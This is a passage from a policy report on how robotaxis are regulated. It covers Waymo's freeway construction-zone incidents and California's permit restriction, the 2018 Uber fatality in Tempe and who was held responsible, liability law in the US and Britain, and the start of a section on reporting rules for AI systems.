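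Koopman proposed supplementing recalls with a federal driving test and a points system. The test would cover high-risk situations such as school buses, red lights and rail crossings. He accepted that passing would not prove a car safe, but said the test would keep clearly incapable cars off the road and give NHTSA firmer grounds for a recall. Under the points system, which would resemble the one for human drivers, repeated dangerous violations would force a company to stop driving in the conditions where they occurred. He argued that a person with dozens of school-bus violations would probably have lost their licence.

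At two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet was driving about as far as 7,700 average Americans, so under a points system designed for one person's licence, it would collect points quickly even if it drove better than they did. A points system for fleets would have to count violations relative to exposure. For school buses, the best measure of exposure is the number of stopped buses the cars encounter, a figure NHTSA requested from Waymo in December 2025. If companies had to publish that figure with every recall of this kind, along with the violations before and after the update, anyone could check whether the fix had worked.

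## Permission to operate and its withdrawal

A recall requires a company to repair its cars, but it doesn't determine whether they may stay on the road in the meantime. California decides that through permits, which give a company advance, conditional permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal, such as carrying the public in a car with no driver.

Permits and recalls also differ in who bears the burden of proof. NHTSA generally has to establish a safety defect before it can order a recall, whereas a permit holder has to keep the regulator satisfied that its cars are safe on the roads they use. A regulator with good reason to doubt this can stop or restrict the service before the cause of the problem is known. But its decision applies only in the state that issued the permit, while a recall applies nationwide.

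### How California grants permission

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the state's latest rules on 28 April 2026. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to serve the public. Each testing stage requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

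Fifty thousand test miles can expose mistakes that a system makes often, but they can't show that it is as safe as a human driver. Waymo's fleet now covers that distance in a little over two hours. At the human rate in Waymo's benchmark, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a company could expect 0.19 injury crashes in 50,000 miles, so most companies would have none. Even a system with ten times that crash rate would have about a 15% chance of finishing the stage without one. The DMV therefore has to grant permission on incomplete evidence, which makes its power to change the permit later more important.

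The permit also sets where the cars may drive. Before 21 November 2025, Waymo had to keep to the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north and mainly to the city of Los Angeles in the south, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). The DMV then approved a much larger area. Waymo still needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers in San Diego.

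CPUC approval can take more than six months. Waymo submitted one filing on 28 January 2026 and supplemented it in May, and CPUC staff approved it on 14 August.

### Taking it away in steps

When the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023, it stopped the whole driverless service at once. A regulator with no milder option may hesitate to act on a fault that appears on only one type of road. The DMV can now restrict a permit instead, for example by ruling out certain roads or weather or by capping the number of cars. The table shows three measures of increasing severity.

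| Measure | Who decides | What the company loses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency zone | Local emergency officials | Access to one area until the incident ends | Streets around a fire |
| Permit restriction | DMV | Certain roads, conditions or vehicles | Waymo's freeway driving, November 2026 |
| Permit suspension | DMV | The right to operate under the permit | Cruise, October 2023 |

Emergency zones work fastest. Officials send the company an electronic request, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Such a zone would have helped during the San Francisco power cut, although a stalled car may be unable to leave.

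The DMV can act especially quickly when it finds an "imminent hazard", a danger so serious and close that people would be exposed to it during a full investigation. It used this ground against Waymo in November 2026 although nobody had been injured. Waymo had not yet found a lasting fix at the time.

### Thirteen entries in the spring

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years of driving on California's freeways without paying passengers, according to Paoletto. The trouble with construction zones began about five months later.

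On 11 April 2026 a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events the next day. It restricted freeway driving until the company improved how its cars learned about closures and responded to them, according to Waymo's recall report, amended in July.

In the next entries, on 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a freeway lane and into active construction. Waymo found that the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The Washington Times (2026) quoted one passenger, Elliot Slade, who described the car as "freaking out" as the lanes merged. None of the 13 entries caused a collision or an injury, according to Transport Topics'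 *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. Its Safety Board first discussed the problem on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided a week later to recall 3,871 vehicles, all the cars that could then drive on freeways without a human.

In the first version of its recall report, Waymo promised better software but gave no date. The published form is dated 17 June, even though the company had begun installing new software the day before. NHTSA (2026) recorded the report's date as 12 June, so Waymo may have written this version before the update was ready.

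The new software recognised construction zones better, prioritised them over other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. It also improved how the cars responded to emergency vehicles in those zones. Waymo changed its operations to identify planned closures earlier.

Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, 37 days after the May restriction. The last car received the update on 29 June, so presumably only updated cars went back at first. By its own account, Waymo decided when to stop and when to start again. The DMV later referred to "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the May entries, but it is unclear whether the department had ordered any of them.

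### The autumn entries and the Burlingame date

The improvement did not last. Waymo counted eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to Rivers. The first of these came 98 days after Waymo returned to freeways.

The DMV based its order mainly on an incident near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, in which three Waymos entered a construction closure on US Route 101. The evidence supports 9 November as the date much better than the 5 November date Potter gives. Waymo's recall report describes three vehicles entering lanes coned off for construction on 9 November, though it may not prove that this was the Burlingame incident. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on Tuesday 17 November, also places the Burlingame incident in the previous week.

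The four days matter because Waymo updated its software in between. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the update, installed on 6 November, was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". If the three cars had entered the closure on 5 November, the update might still have solved the problem. But they apparently entered it on 9 November, so either the update had failed to keep them out or they had not yet received it. Neither explanation would have reassured the DMV, which had already seen one fix fail to last.

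The other incident the DMV cited happened on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, probably on 10 November. Potter dates it 6 November, but Potter and Rivers place it a day after the Burlingame entries, and KQED puts the two incidents in the same week. Highway patrol officers were running a traffic break, in which police drive across the lanes ahead of traffic to slow it down. A Waymo tried to pass them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before an officer blocked its way. A human driver would probably have understood what the police were doing, even without knowing the term.

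### The freeway ban

The DMV's order took effect on 11 November. It restricted both Waymo's driverless testing permit and its deployment permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so Waymo could not keep running empty driverless cars on the freeways, even as tests. It can still test there with a trained specialist in the driver's seat, and its cars can still carry passengers on ordinary streets.

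Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, said the hazard came from "recurring incursions" into zones with workers, vehicles and equipment. The repetition seems to have mattered a lot to the DMV. It had to show only that the cars kept doing something dangerous after earlier attempts to stop it, not that any single entry was likely to kill someone.

Waymo also halted freeway rides in the three areas outside California where it offered them, saying it wanted to evaluate its performance. The order and the wider halt became public on 17 November, six days after the ban began. Passengers in Phoenix and Miami had as much reason as those in San Francisco to want to know that a regulator had found the same software dangerous.

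Waymo filed its two recalls on 19 November, eight days after the DMV acted. Each covers 4,488 vehicles and includes the newer sixth-generation system, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth. The interim remedy in the closed-lane recall is to keep the cars off freeways, which the DMV had already required in California.

The other recall resulted from a collision in which a Waymo had been following an officer's directions at an intersection before something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal. The collision did not happen on a freeway, but it is relevant to whether the cars can return to freeways because the DMV wants evidence that they can handle emergency scenes as well as construction zones.

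The DMV has set no date for lifting the ban. Waymo must first demonstrate that its corrective action works, and the department will review what it submits. This requirement is the biggest difference from an ordinary recall. Waymo could return to freeways in June after updating its software, but in November it had to convince the DMV that the software was good enough before resuming freeway rides in California. It could legally resume them sooner in the other states, although the recall commits it to finding a remedy.

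### Acting before anyone is hurt

Waymo reported no collisions in the 24 closed-lane events, 13 in the spring and 11 in the autumn. The company told Potter that the incidents were "largely isolated". Was the DMV right to treat them as an imminent hazard?

The clean record is limited evidence of safety. If each entry had a 5% chance of ending in a collision, a run of 24 without one would still happen about 29% of the time. By the rule of three, the data cannot rule out a collision risk of about 12% per entry. A risk close to that would be intolerable around people working on foot beside fast traffic. The entries were also not independent. Seven happened in one area on one day and five in another, so the 24 entries tested fewer than 24 separate situations.

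This clustering is also a reason to act early. Because the cars share software, the first entry was a warning about thousands of them.

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman argued that a company that put safety first would have investigated after the entry on 11 April and considered standing down its cars straight away. Standing down that day would have prevented the five entries on 19 April. He also saw a pattern, because Waymo had earlier tried quick fixes for flooded roads and school buses and then had more incidents of both kinds. The May entries partly support him. Waymo had responded in April to cars that missed ramp closure signs, but the Bay Area cars then entered by driving between cones.

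However, a rule that stopped the fleet after every strange event would halt service often, because Waymo's cars drive more than half a million miles a day and will regularly do something unexpected. When the cars are kept off the freeway, some passengers will take human-driven cars instead. Nobody outside the company can tell whether this makes them safer, because Waymo has published no separate freeway crash rate. There is also no count of how many closures Waymo's cars passed correctly, or of how often human drivers enter closed lanes.

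These gaps would be a stronger objection to a total ban than to one limited to freeways. The restriction affected a service that Waymo offered in only five of its areas, and it did not change the rest of the permit. The road workers bore much of the risk of the entries without benefiting from the rides, so a regulator has more reason to be cautious on their behalf than for passengers who chose to ride.

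The regulator also needs the company to keep counting its near misses. None of the 24 events was a reportable crash under NHTSA's order, and much of the detail comes from Waymo's own recall reports. If a company expects the regulator to restrict its permit after every candid report, it has a reason to define incidents narrowly or look for them less carefully. A limited restriction reduces this incentive because the company has less to lose than under a full suspension. Independent evidence also helps, such as the motorist's video of the traffic break and the notices that California police have been able to issue since July.

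### Arizona and Texas

Arizona and California handled Uber differently. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a testing permit, arguing that it did not need one because a person sat behind the wheel. The California DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber took them by lorry to Arizona, where the governor, Doug Ducey, had welcomed the company.

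Fifteen months later an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe. Eight days after the crash, Ducey ordered the state's transport department to suspend Uber's tests. Arizona could stop a company quickly even though it had asked little of it beforehand. But Ducey acted after a death, and his decision did not depend on an established system for spotting earlier warnings. The Arizona case is relevant again because six of the spring's 13 construction-zone entries took place in Phoenix. Waymo itself restricted its driving there in April, and it stopped its Phoenix freeway rides in November after an order from another state.

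Texas has moved some way towards California's approach. Its 2025 law requires companies to get state authorisation before running driverless cars commercially, and lets the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles suspend or restrict that authorisation if the cars endanger the public. The requirement came into force only in 2026, too late to help the Austin school district in the first months of the school-bus case. A separate Texas law from 2017 prevents cities from making their own rules for automated vehicles.

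The Texas system is newer and requires less proof in advance. Companies largely certify for themselves that their cars can obey traffic law, record data and stop safely after a failure. California also relies on company documents, but companies must go through stages of testing first. It is hard to judge whether those stages screen out bad systems, because Waymo passed them and still had trouble with construction zones.

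### A wider freeze in China

Chinese cities issue permits for robotaxi trials within national guidelines. On 31 March 2026, about a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, which police attributed to a system malfunction. Bloomberg reported the following month that Chinese authorities had responded by suspending new permits for autonomous vehicles, including for other companies.

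The failure resembled Waymo's stalls during the San Francisco power cut, but the reported response was much broader. California restricted one company on one type of road, while a freeze on new permits would stop several companies from expanding, whether or not their software had the same fault. A freeze could be sensible if officials thought other fleets might also stop all at once, because relying on a shared network or control centre gives any fleet a similar weakness. But it would also punish companies that may have designed their systems better.

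The two measures also restrict different things. The DMV took Waymo off roads it was already using. A halt to new permits limits growth but can leave existing cars running, so it does less to help someone stuck behind one of them.

### The federal bills

State permits exist partly because no federal safety standard covers how well an automated driving system (ADS) drives. Where a federal standard does cover an aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state cannot set a different one. California therefore could not write its own headlight standard, but it can decide whether Waymo's software handles traffic cones adequately.

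Congress has considered closing this gap for almost a decade. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of an ADS but left them in control of matters such as registration, insurance and traffic law. A companion bill stalled in the Senate. Representative Bob Latta revived the name and much of the approach in the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which a House subcommittee took up early in the year. The bill had not displaced California's powers when the DMV issued its freeway order in November, and the state's ban still stood in early December.

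It is unclear whether the freeway order would survive a law of this kind. Waymo could argue that the DMV was regulating performance, because it banned the cars over how their software handled construction zones and would let them back only if the software improved. California could reply that deciding which vehicles may use a freeway is ordinary traffic regulation, like keeping bicycles off one. The outcome would depend on what the law's wording counts as performance.

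### Should the states keep this power?

Speed is the usual argument for state permits, and the freeway case partly supports it. The DMV acted two days after the entries of 9 November, while the recall took ten days. But the ban came 41 days after the first autumn incident. In the spring, Waymo had halted its freeway driving after the Bay Area incidents, 38 days after the first entry and without a public order from the state. A permit lets a regulator act quickly once it decides to, but that helps less if the regulator learns about the early incidents late.

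A better argument for state oversight is local knowledge. State officials plan freeway closures, employ the people who work in them and direct the police who run traffic breaks, and they can talk to those people the morning after an incident. NHTSA's staff can ask for the same information, but they oversee every kind of vehicle in the country and have less reason to know how one state's police slow traffic.

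Companies object that rules differ from state to state. A robotaxi runs much the same software in Phoenix as in Los Angeles, so separate permits and reports can duplicate work without making the car safer. This extra work has not prevented Waymo from reaching 15 metropolitan areas. Jeff Farrah, who heads the industry's trade association, welcomed California's April rules as a "clear, workable path", according to California Insider. The objection is stronger for long-distance lorries, which may cross several states in one trip.

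Driverless trucks also illustrate the complaint about politics. California kept heavy ones off its roads for years, partly because of opposition from organised labour, according to FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*. Unions supported bills to restrict or ban them, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed at least one. The DMV published draft rules to allow the trucks in April 2025 and adopted the final version a year later. Protecting drivers' jobs may be a legitimate aim, but it is separate from road safety, and pursuing it through safety permits without saying so is poor policy.

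Public pressure may also influence decisions about a particular company. The clip of the traffic break had spread widely before the freeway ban became public. The DMV gave construction zones as its main reason, and the recall report confirms the pattern the agency described, so the decision looks justified. But the DMV might have responded more slowly to an equally dangerous error that nobody filmed.

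Moving the power to Washington would not remove politics, since federal agencies also answer to politicians. It would make the rules more uniform, and it could stop a company from moving to a state with looser rules, as Uber did in 2016. A federal minimum would achieve that while leaving states free to add conditions for their own roads. Overriding the states is riskier, because NHTSA does not license robotaxis before they carry the public. If Congress took away the states' power to issue permits without giving NHTSA a similar power, a company in Waymo's position could return to the freeway on its own judgement unless the agency could establish a defect or persuade the company to wait.

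## Who answers for a crash

California's freeway ban kept Waymo's cars away from road workers, but compensation for injuries and punishment for causing them come from civil and criminal law, not permit decisions. One crash can lead to permit, civil and criminal proceedings.

Criminal responsibility means a court can punish a person or company for an offence. Prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and serious offences usually require a guilty state of mind, such as recklessness or criminal negligence. Civil responsibility means having to pay for harm, and the injured person normally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Regulatory responsibility means answering to an agency that can fine a company, compel a recall or withdraw a permit, even if no employee did anything wrong.

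Removing the human driver leaves a gap mainly in criminal and traffic law, where many offences apply to a person who drives. An injured pedestrian can still sue a robotaxi company, and NHTSA can still investigate its software. But software cannot commit a crime, and prosecutors may struggle to find an engineer or manager whose conduct was bad enough to charge. After the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle, prosecutors charged only the woman sitting in the driver's seat.

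### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had been driving itself for 19 minutes on a route that Uber's test fleet had covered about 50,000 times. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person on board, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the system failed. There was no crosswalk where Herzberg was crossing, although a brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a path.

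According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the automated driving system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
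| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it had no record that Herzberg was moving steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along it. Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, even though its human operators routinely encountered them and trained for them.

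At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds, she was too far into the lane for that to work, and the system detected an emergency.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber had restricted emergency braking in two ways, one of them in its own software. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. Because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing, the software then held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard. It did not alert the operator during that second. Afterward, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

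A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had instantly reached a deceleration of 7 m/s² when the system recognised the emergency, it would have hit her at about 17 mph. With Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. So removing the one-second delay would not have helped much by itself. The car needed to predict her path sooner or brake much more sharply.

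The other restriction was that Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking were off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo so both systems could run together.

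### The safety driver

The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and Vasquez spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked afterwards.

Accounts differ on what the backup driver was looking at. She told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's log contradicts this. The NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone, on which her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, although the footage from inside the car did not show where the phone was. Her lawyers later said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on a second phone on her knee, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous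 Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). If she was reading work messages, she was still neglecting the road, but Uber would share more of the blame for the distraction.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. It found that the probable cause was that Vasquez, distracted by her phone throughout the trip, failed to monitor the road and the automated system.

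It also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars. It rarely checked the footage from the cameras pointing at its operators. Even so, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. The other contributing factors listed were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

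An investigator can name a distracted driver as the main cause of a crash and still conclude that preventing the next one depends on other people. The NTSB did so in Vasquez's case. It directed all six of its recommendations to Uber, NHTSA, Arizona and an association of state motor vehicle agencies, asking them to manage the risks of testing better.

### Prosecuting the driver and not the company

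The county attorney for Tempe had previously worked with Uber, so prosecutors in Yavapai, another Arizona county, decided whether to charge the company. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). Because clearing Uber removed the conflict of interest, she returned the case to the original office for further review. She also recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see, since the crash video probably didn't show the conditions accurately.

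One weakness of Polk's decision to clear Uber is that she made it more than eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report, which included findings about Uber's safety culture. Those findings might not have justified a charge, because inadequate supervision is not automatically a crime. But without Polk's reasons, the public can't tell whether she found too little evidence, thought the law did not cover the company's conduct or saw the driver's distraction as the decisive cause.

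Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence could become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame, saying that a crash was bound to happen eventually with only one employee in the car.

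### Blaming the nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the Tempe crash as an example of a wider pattern in which a human operator with limited control takes the blame for a failure. This protects the reputation of the technology and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Elish developed the idea from older accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps, and early news coverage blamed human error. But the control room had no instrument that directly showed the water level, which the operators needed to know, and managers had put up with maintenance problems for weeks. Elish noted that the first headlines about the Tempe crash were about Uber's car, but the coverage soon turned to the safety driver. The police chief suggested within days that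 Uber was probably not at fault.

The reply is that Vasquez had more control than this account implies. She could have taken over at any moment by touching the brake or turning the wheel. Uber had trained her, its rules banned phones, and her main job was to watch the road. The prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only". Police called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019).

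This is a good reason to hold Vasquez responsible, but not to excuse Uber. She could control the car, but not whether a colleague sat beside her, whether the Volvo's emergency braking was on or whether anybody checked the cameras. The NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and noted that people are very poor at watching for rare failures. Uber relied on her attention to make up for the flaws in software it knew was unfinished. Elish wrote about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and her argument is more persuasive as a criticism of how lightly Uber escaped than as a defence of Vasquez.

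Elish suggested that when there is no safety driver to blame, people might blame other motorists, and pointed to the rear-end collisions in Google's early tests. Google attributed nearly all its crashes to human drivers, but its cars may have contributed by driving in ways that the people behind them did not expect.

### A traffic stop with nobody to ticket

In September 2025, police running a drink-driving operation in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn. The car pulled over for their lights and siren, and officers spoke to a Waymo representative through its two-way link. But they could not write a ticket for a moving violation, because there was no human driver and their forms did not allow for a driverless car, Particle News reported.

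The gap did not extend to parking, because a parking ticket can go to a vehicle's owner. Waymo received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, totaling $957,008, or about $115 each, according to Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026). Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports that 4,131 of them were issued in 2026. If Waymo had about 1,200 cars in the city, each got roughly one ticket every two months that year. The fines haven't stopped the company from parking illegally, and at that rate it may simply treat them as a business expense.

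California could have filled the gap by treating the company as the driver. Texas did something similar in 2017, when it made the owner of an automated driving system the operator under traffic law. California instead introduced its notice of noncompliance in July 2026. The notice carries no fine, as Wheelfront points out, so Fox LA's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* exaggerates when it describes the notice as mirroring the consequences for human drivers.

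According to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer who stops a robotaxi can leave a notice of noncompliance with the car's registration papers or give it to a company representative who comes to the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer delivers the notice to the company's address. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving appeared dangerous. A company that doesn't forward a notice can lose its permit.

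The DMV then investigates and decides what the company must fix. If the company can't fix the problem, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to a DMV statement quoted by The Washington Times (2026). This could be a far heavier penalty than a ticket. It also suits a fleet better, since a fine for one U-turn would not fix the software in thousands of other cars. But a minor violation may have no visible consequence, and the DMV relies on the company to forward a complaint about itself. The deadline could also be hard to enforce when an officer leaves the notice in an empty car, because it may be unclear when the company received it.

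There is little public evidence of how the notices are working. The DMV does not appear to have published a count of notices by early December, five months after they became available. The Waymo that tried to pass highway patrol officers in November would have been an obvious case for a priority notice, but it is unclear whether the officers issued one.

### Claims for damages

A person injured by a robotaxi can usually sue for negligence, product liability or both. Negligence means that someone's failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. In a product liability claim, the injured person might argue that the product's design was unreasonably dangerous, that the particular unit was badly made or that the manufacturer gave inadequate warnings. In many American states, the manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care.

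In the Tempe crash, a negligence claim could have focused on Vasquez's distraction, for which an employer is normally liable, or on Uber's decision to remove the second operator. A product claim could have focused on software that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. That claim might have been harder to make, because strict product liability traditionally applies to companies that sell or distribute a product, and Uber was testing its own car. A robotaxi company that keeps its cars and sells only rides could raise a similar objection.

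Courts also have to decide what to compare the software with. In a negligence claim, a lawyer might ask whether a careful human would have slowed down, as Koopman asked about the Santa Monica collision. In a design claim, the lawyer may have to identify a safer alternative design, which requires the company's records and expensive experts. That expense is worthwhile after a death but not for minor damage to a car.

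Many claims never reach a judgment. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. Cruise also settled with the woman its robotaxi dragged. Settlements pay people sooner and spare them a trial, but they leave other victims and companies without a court ruling on how carefully a robotaxi should drive.

The most prominent recent verdict on automated steering concerns a privately owned Tesla. In Key Largo, Florida, in 2019, a driver using Autopilot was pressing the accelerator as he reached for a phone he had dropped. The car went through a junction, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame. In August 2025 a federal jury put 67% of the fault on him and 33% on Tesla, for a defective design and inadequate warnings. The jury set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla responsible for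 about $42.6 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

The verdict shows that a jury can blame a driver and a manufacturer for the same crash, whereas Arizona's prosecutors did not try to hold both responsible. But it doesn't settle how a court would treat a robotaxi. Much of the case was about whether Tesla had encouraged a driver to rely too much on driver assistance, and that question doesn't arise when a car has no driver.

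Robotaxi claims should be simpler in one respect, because Waymo develops the driving software, owns the cars and runs the service. That makes it the obvious defendant whether the claim is about careless operation or a defective design. The injured person doesn't have to choose between a private driver with limited insurance and a manufacturer with a large legal department. Before companies test or deploy driverless cars, California also requires them to show that they can pay $5 million in damages. Claims would be more complicated if one company wrote the software, another owned the cars and a third employed the remote staff.

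### Britain names a company in advance

Britain has tried to settle who is responsible before robotaxis become common there. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or watching it, ready to intervene immediately. The government must also publish safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard is stricter than the average-driver benchmark in Waymo's crash statistics.

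Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers for how the vehicle drives. The company must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations, which makes it harder to give the role to a subsidiary with no assets. If its cars break traffic law, the regulator can order it to fix the problem, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A robotaxi without a responsible person on board also needs a licensed operator to oversee its journeys.

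Some authorised cars will still have a "user-in-charge", a person on board who is in a position to take control. This person is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but must take over when the car gives adequate warning and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The immunity would protect someone who reads a book while an authorised system drives, but it would not have protected Vasquez, because her job was to watch a test vehicle and intervene. British law could therefore still put much of the blame on a safety driver.

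The Act also creates a "duty of candour", the name used by the Law Commissions, the official bodies whose review led to the Act. The company commits an offence if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds safety information, and the penalties are heavier if the omission is connected to a death or serious injury. The company must nominate an individual who can also be prosecuted. This might have helped at Cruise, where a personally liable senior employee would have had a strong reason to ensure that the first crash report mentioned the dragging. American prosecutors did eventually punish Cruise for the omission, so the main advantage of the British system is that a specific person knows beforehand that they are responsible for disclosure.

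In Britain, statutory inspectors will investigate incidents to learn how to reduce risks, not to establish blame. The NTSB has a similar role, but the transport secretary appoints the British inspectors and runs the department that authorises the vehicles, so they may find it harder than the NTSB does to criticise the regulator.

Britain handles compensation under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else responsible. The victim does not have to prove a software defect. An insurer that handles many such claims is also better able than a victim to pay for the experts a defect case requires.

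Most of this is untested. In June 2025 the government announced that small commercial pilots without a safety driver could begin in spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme, with the full system to follow in the second half of 2027. The pilots can show how permits work in practice, but not whether the immunity or the duty of candour would withstand a contested fatal crash.

### Where remote assistants fit

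Remote assistants could be blamed for the next crash because they are the nearest human involved. In Austin, a Waymo passed a school bus after a remote agent gave a wrong one-word answer. If the car had hit a child, that answer would have been an easy explanation.

But the agent was not driving. Waymo decided what to ask, which images to send, how to train its staff and whether the car should act on a single answer. Waymo would normally be liable for an employee's negligence, though it might dispute liability if the agent worked for a contractor, as Cruise's remote assistants did. It would make sense to prosecute the agent for something like deliberately giving a false answer or ignoring the screen, but not for an honest mistake in a badly designed procedure.

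Unlike an assistant who answers an occasional question, the remote Tesla operator who drove into a fence in Austin was controlling the car, and so had a duty much closer to an ordinary driver's. The British Act makes a similar distinction. A car does not count as travelling autonomously if someone is controlling it, even remotely, or watching it in order to intervene at once, but occasional help from an assistant is compatible with self-driving.

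California avoids this problem for traffic violations by issuing notices to the company, though an officer can tell the remote operator that one is coming. After a serious crash, investigators would still need to establish who was in control at each moment. They would need the question the car sent, the images the remote assistant saw, the assistant's answer, and the time each step took. The company holds all of these records.

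## Reporting rules for other AI systems

A robotaxi crash usually leaves a damaged car and often a police report, so NHTSA can learn of it without relying on the company. When a chatbot or a coding agent fails, the company that runs it may be the only one that knows about it. California, New York and the European Union have written reporting duties for such systems, though some of these duties do not apply yet.

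### What California borrowed from transport

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch for the most powerful AI models. He asked a group of academics for advice on what to do instead. Their answer, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended that government collect reports of harm from AI systems already in use.

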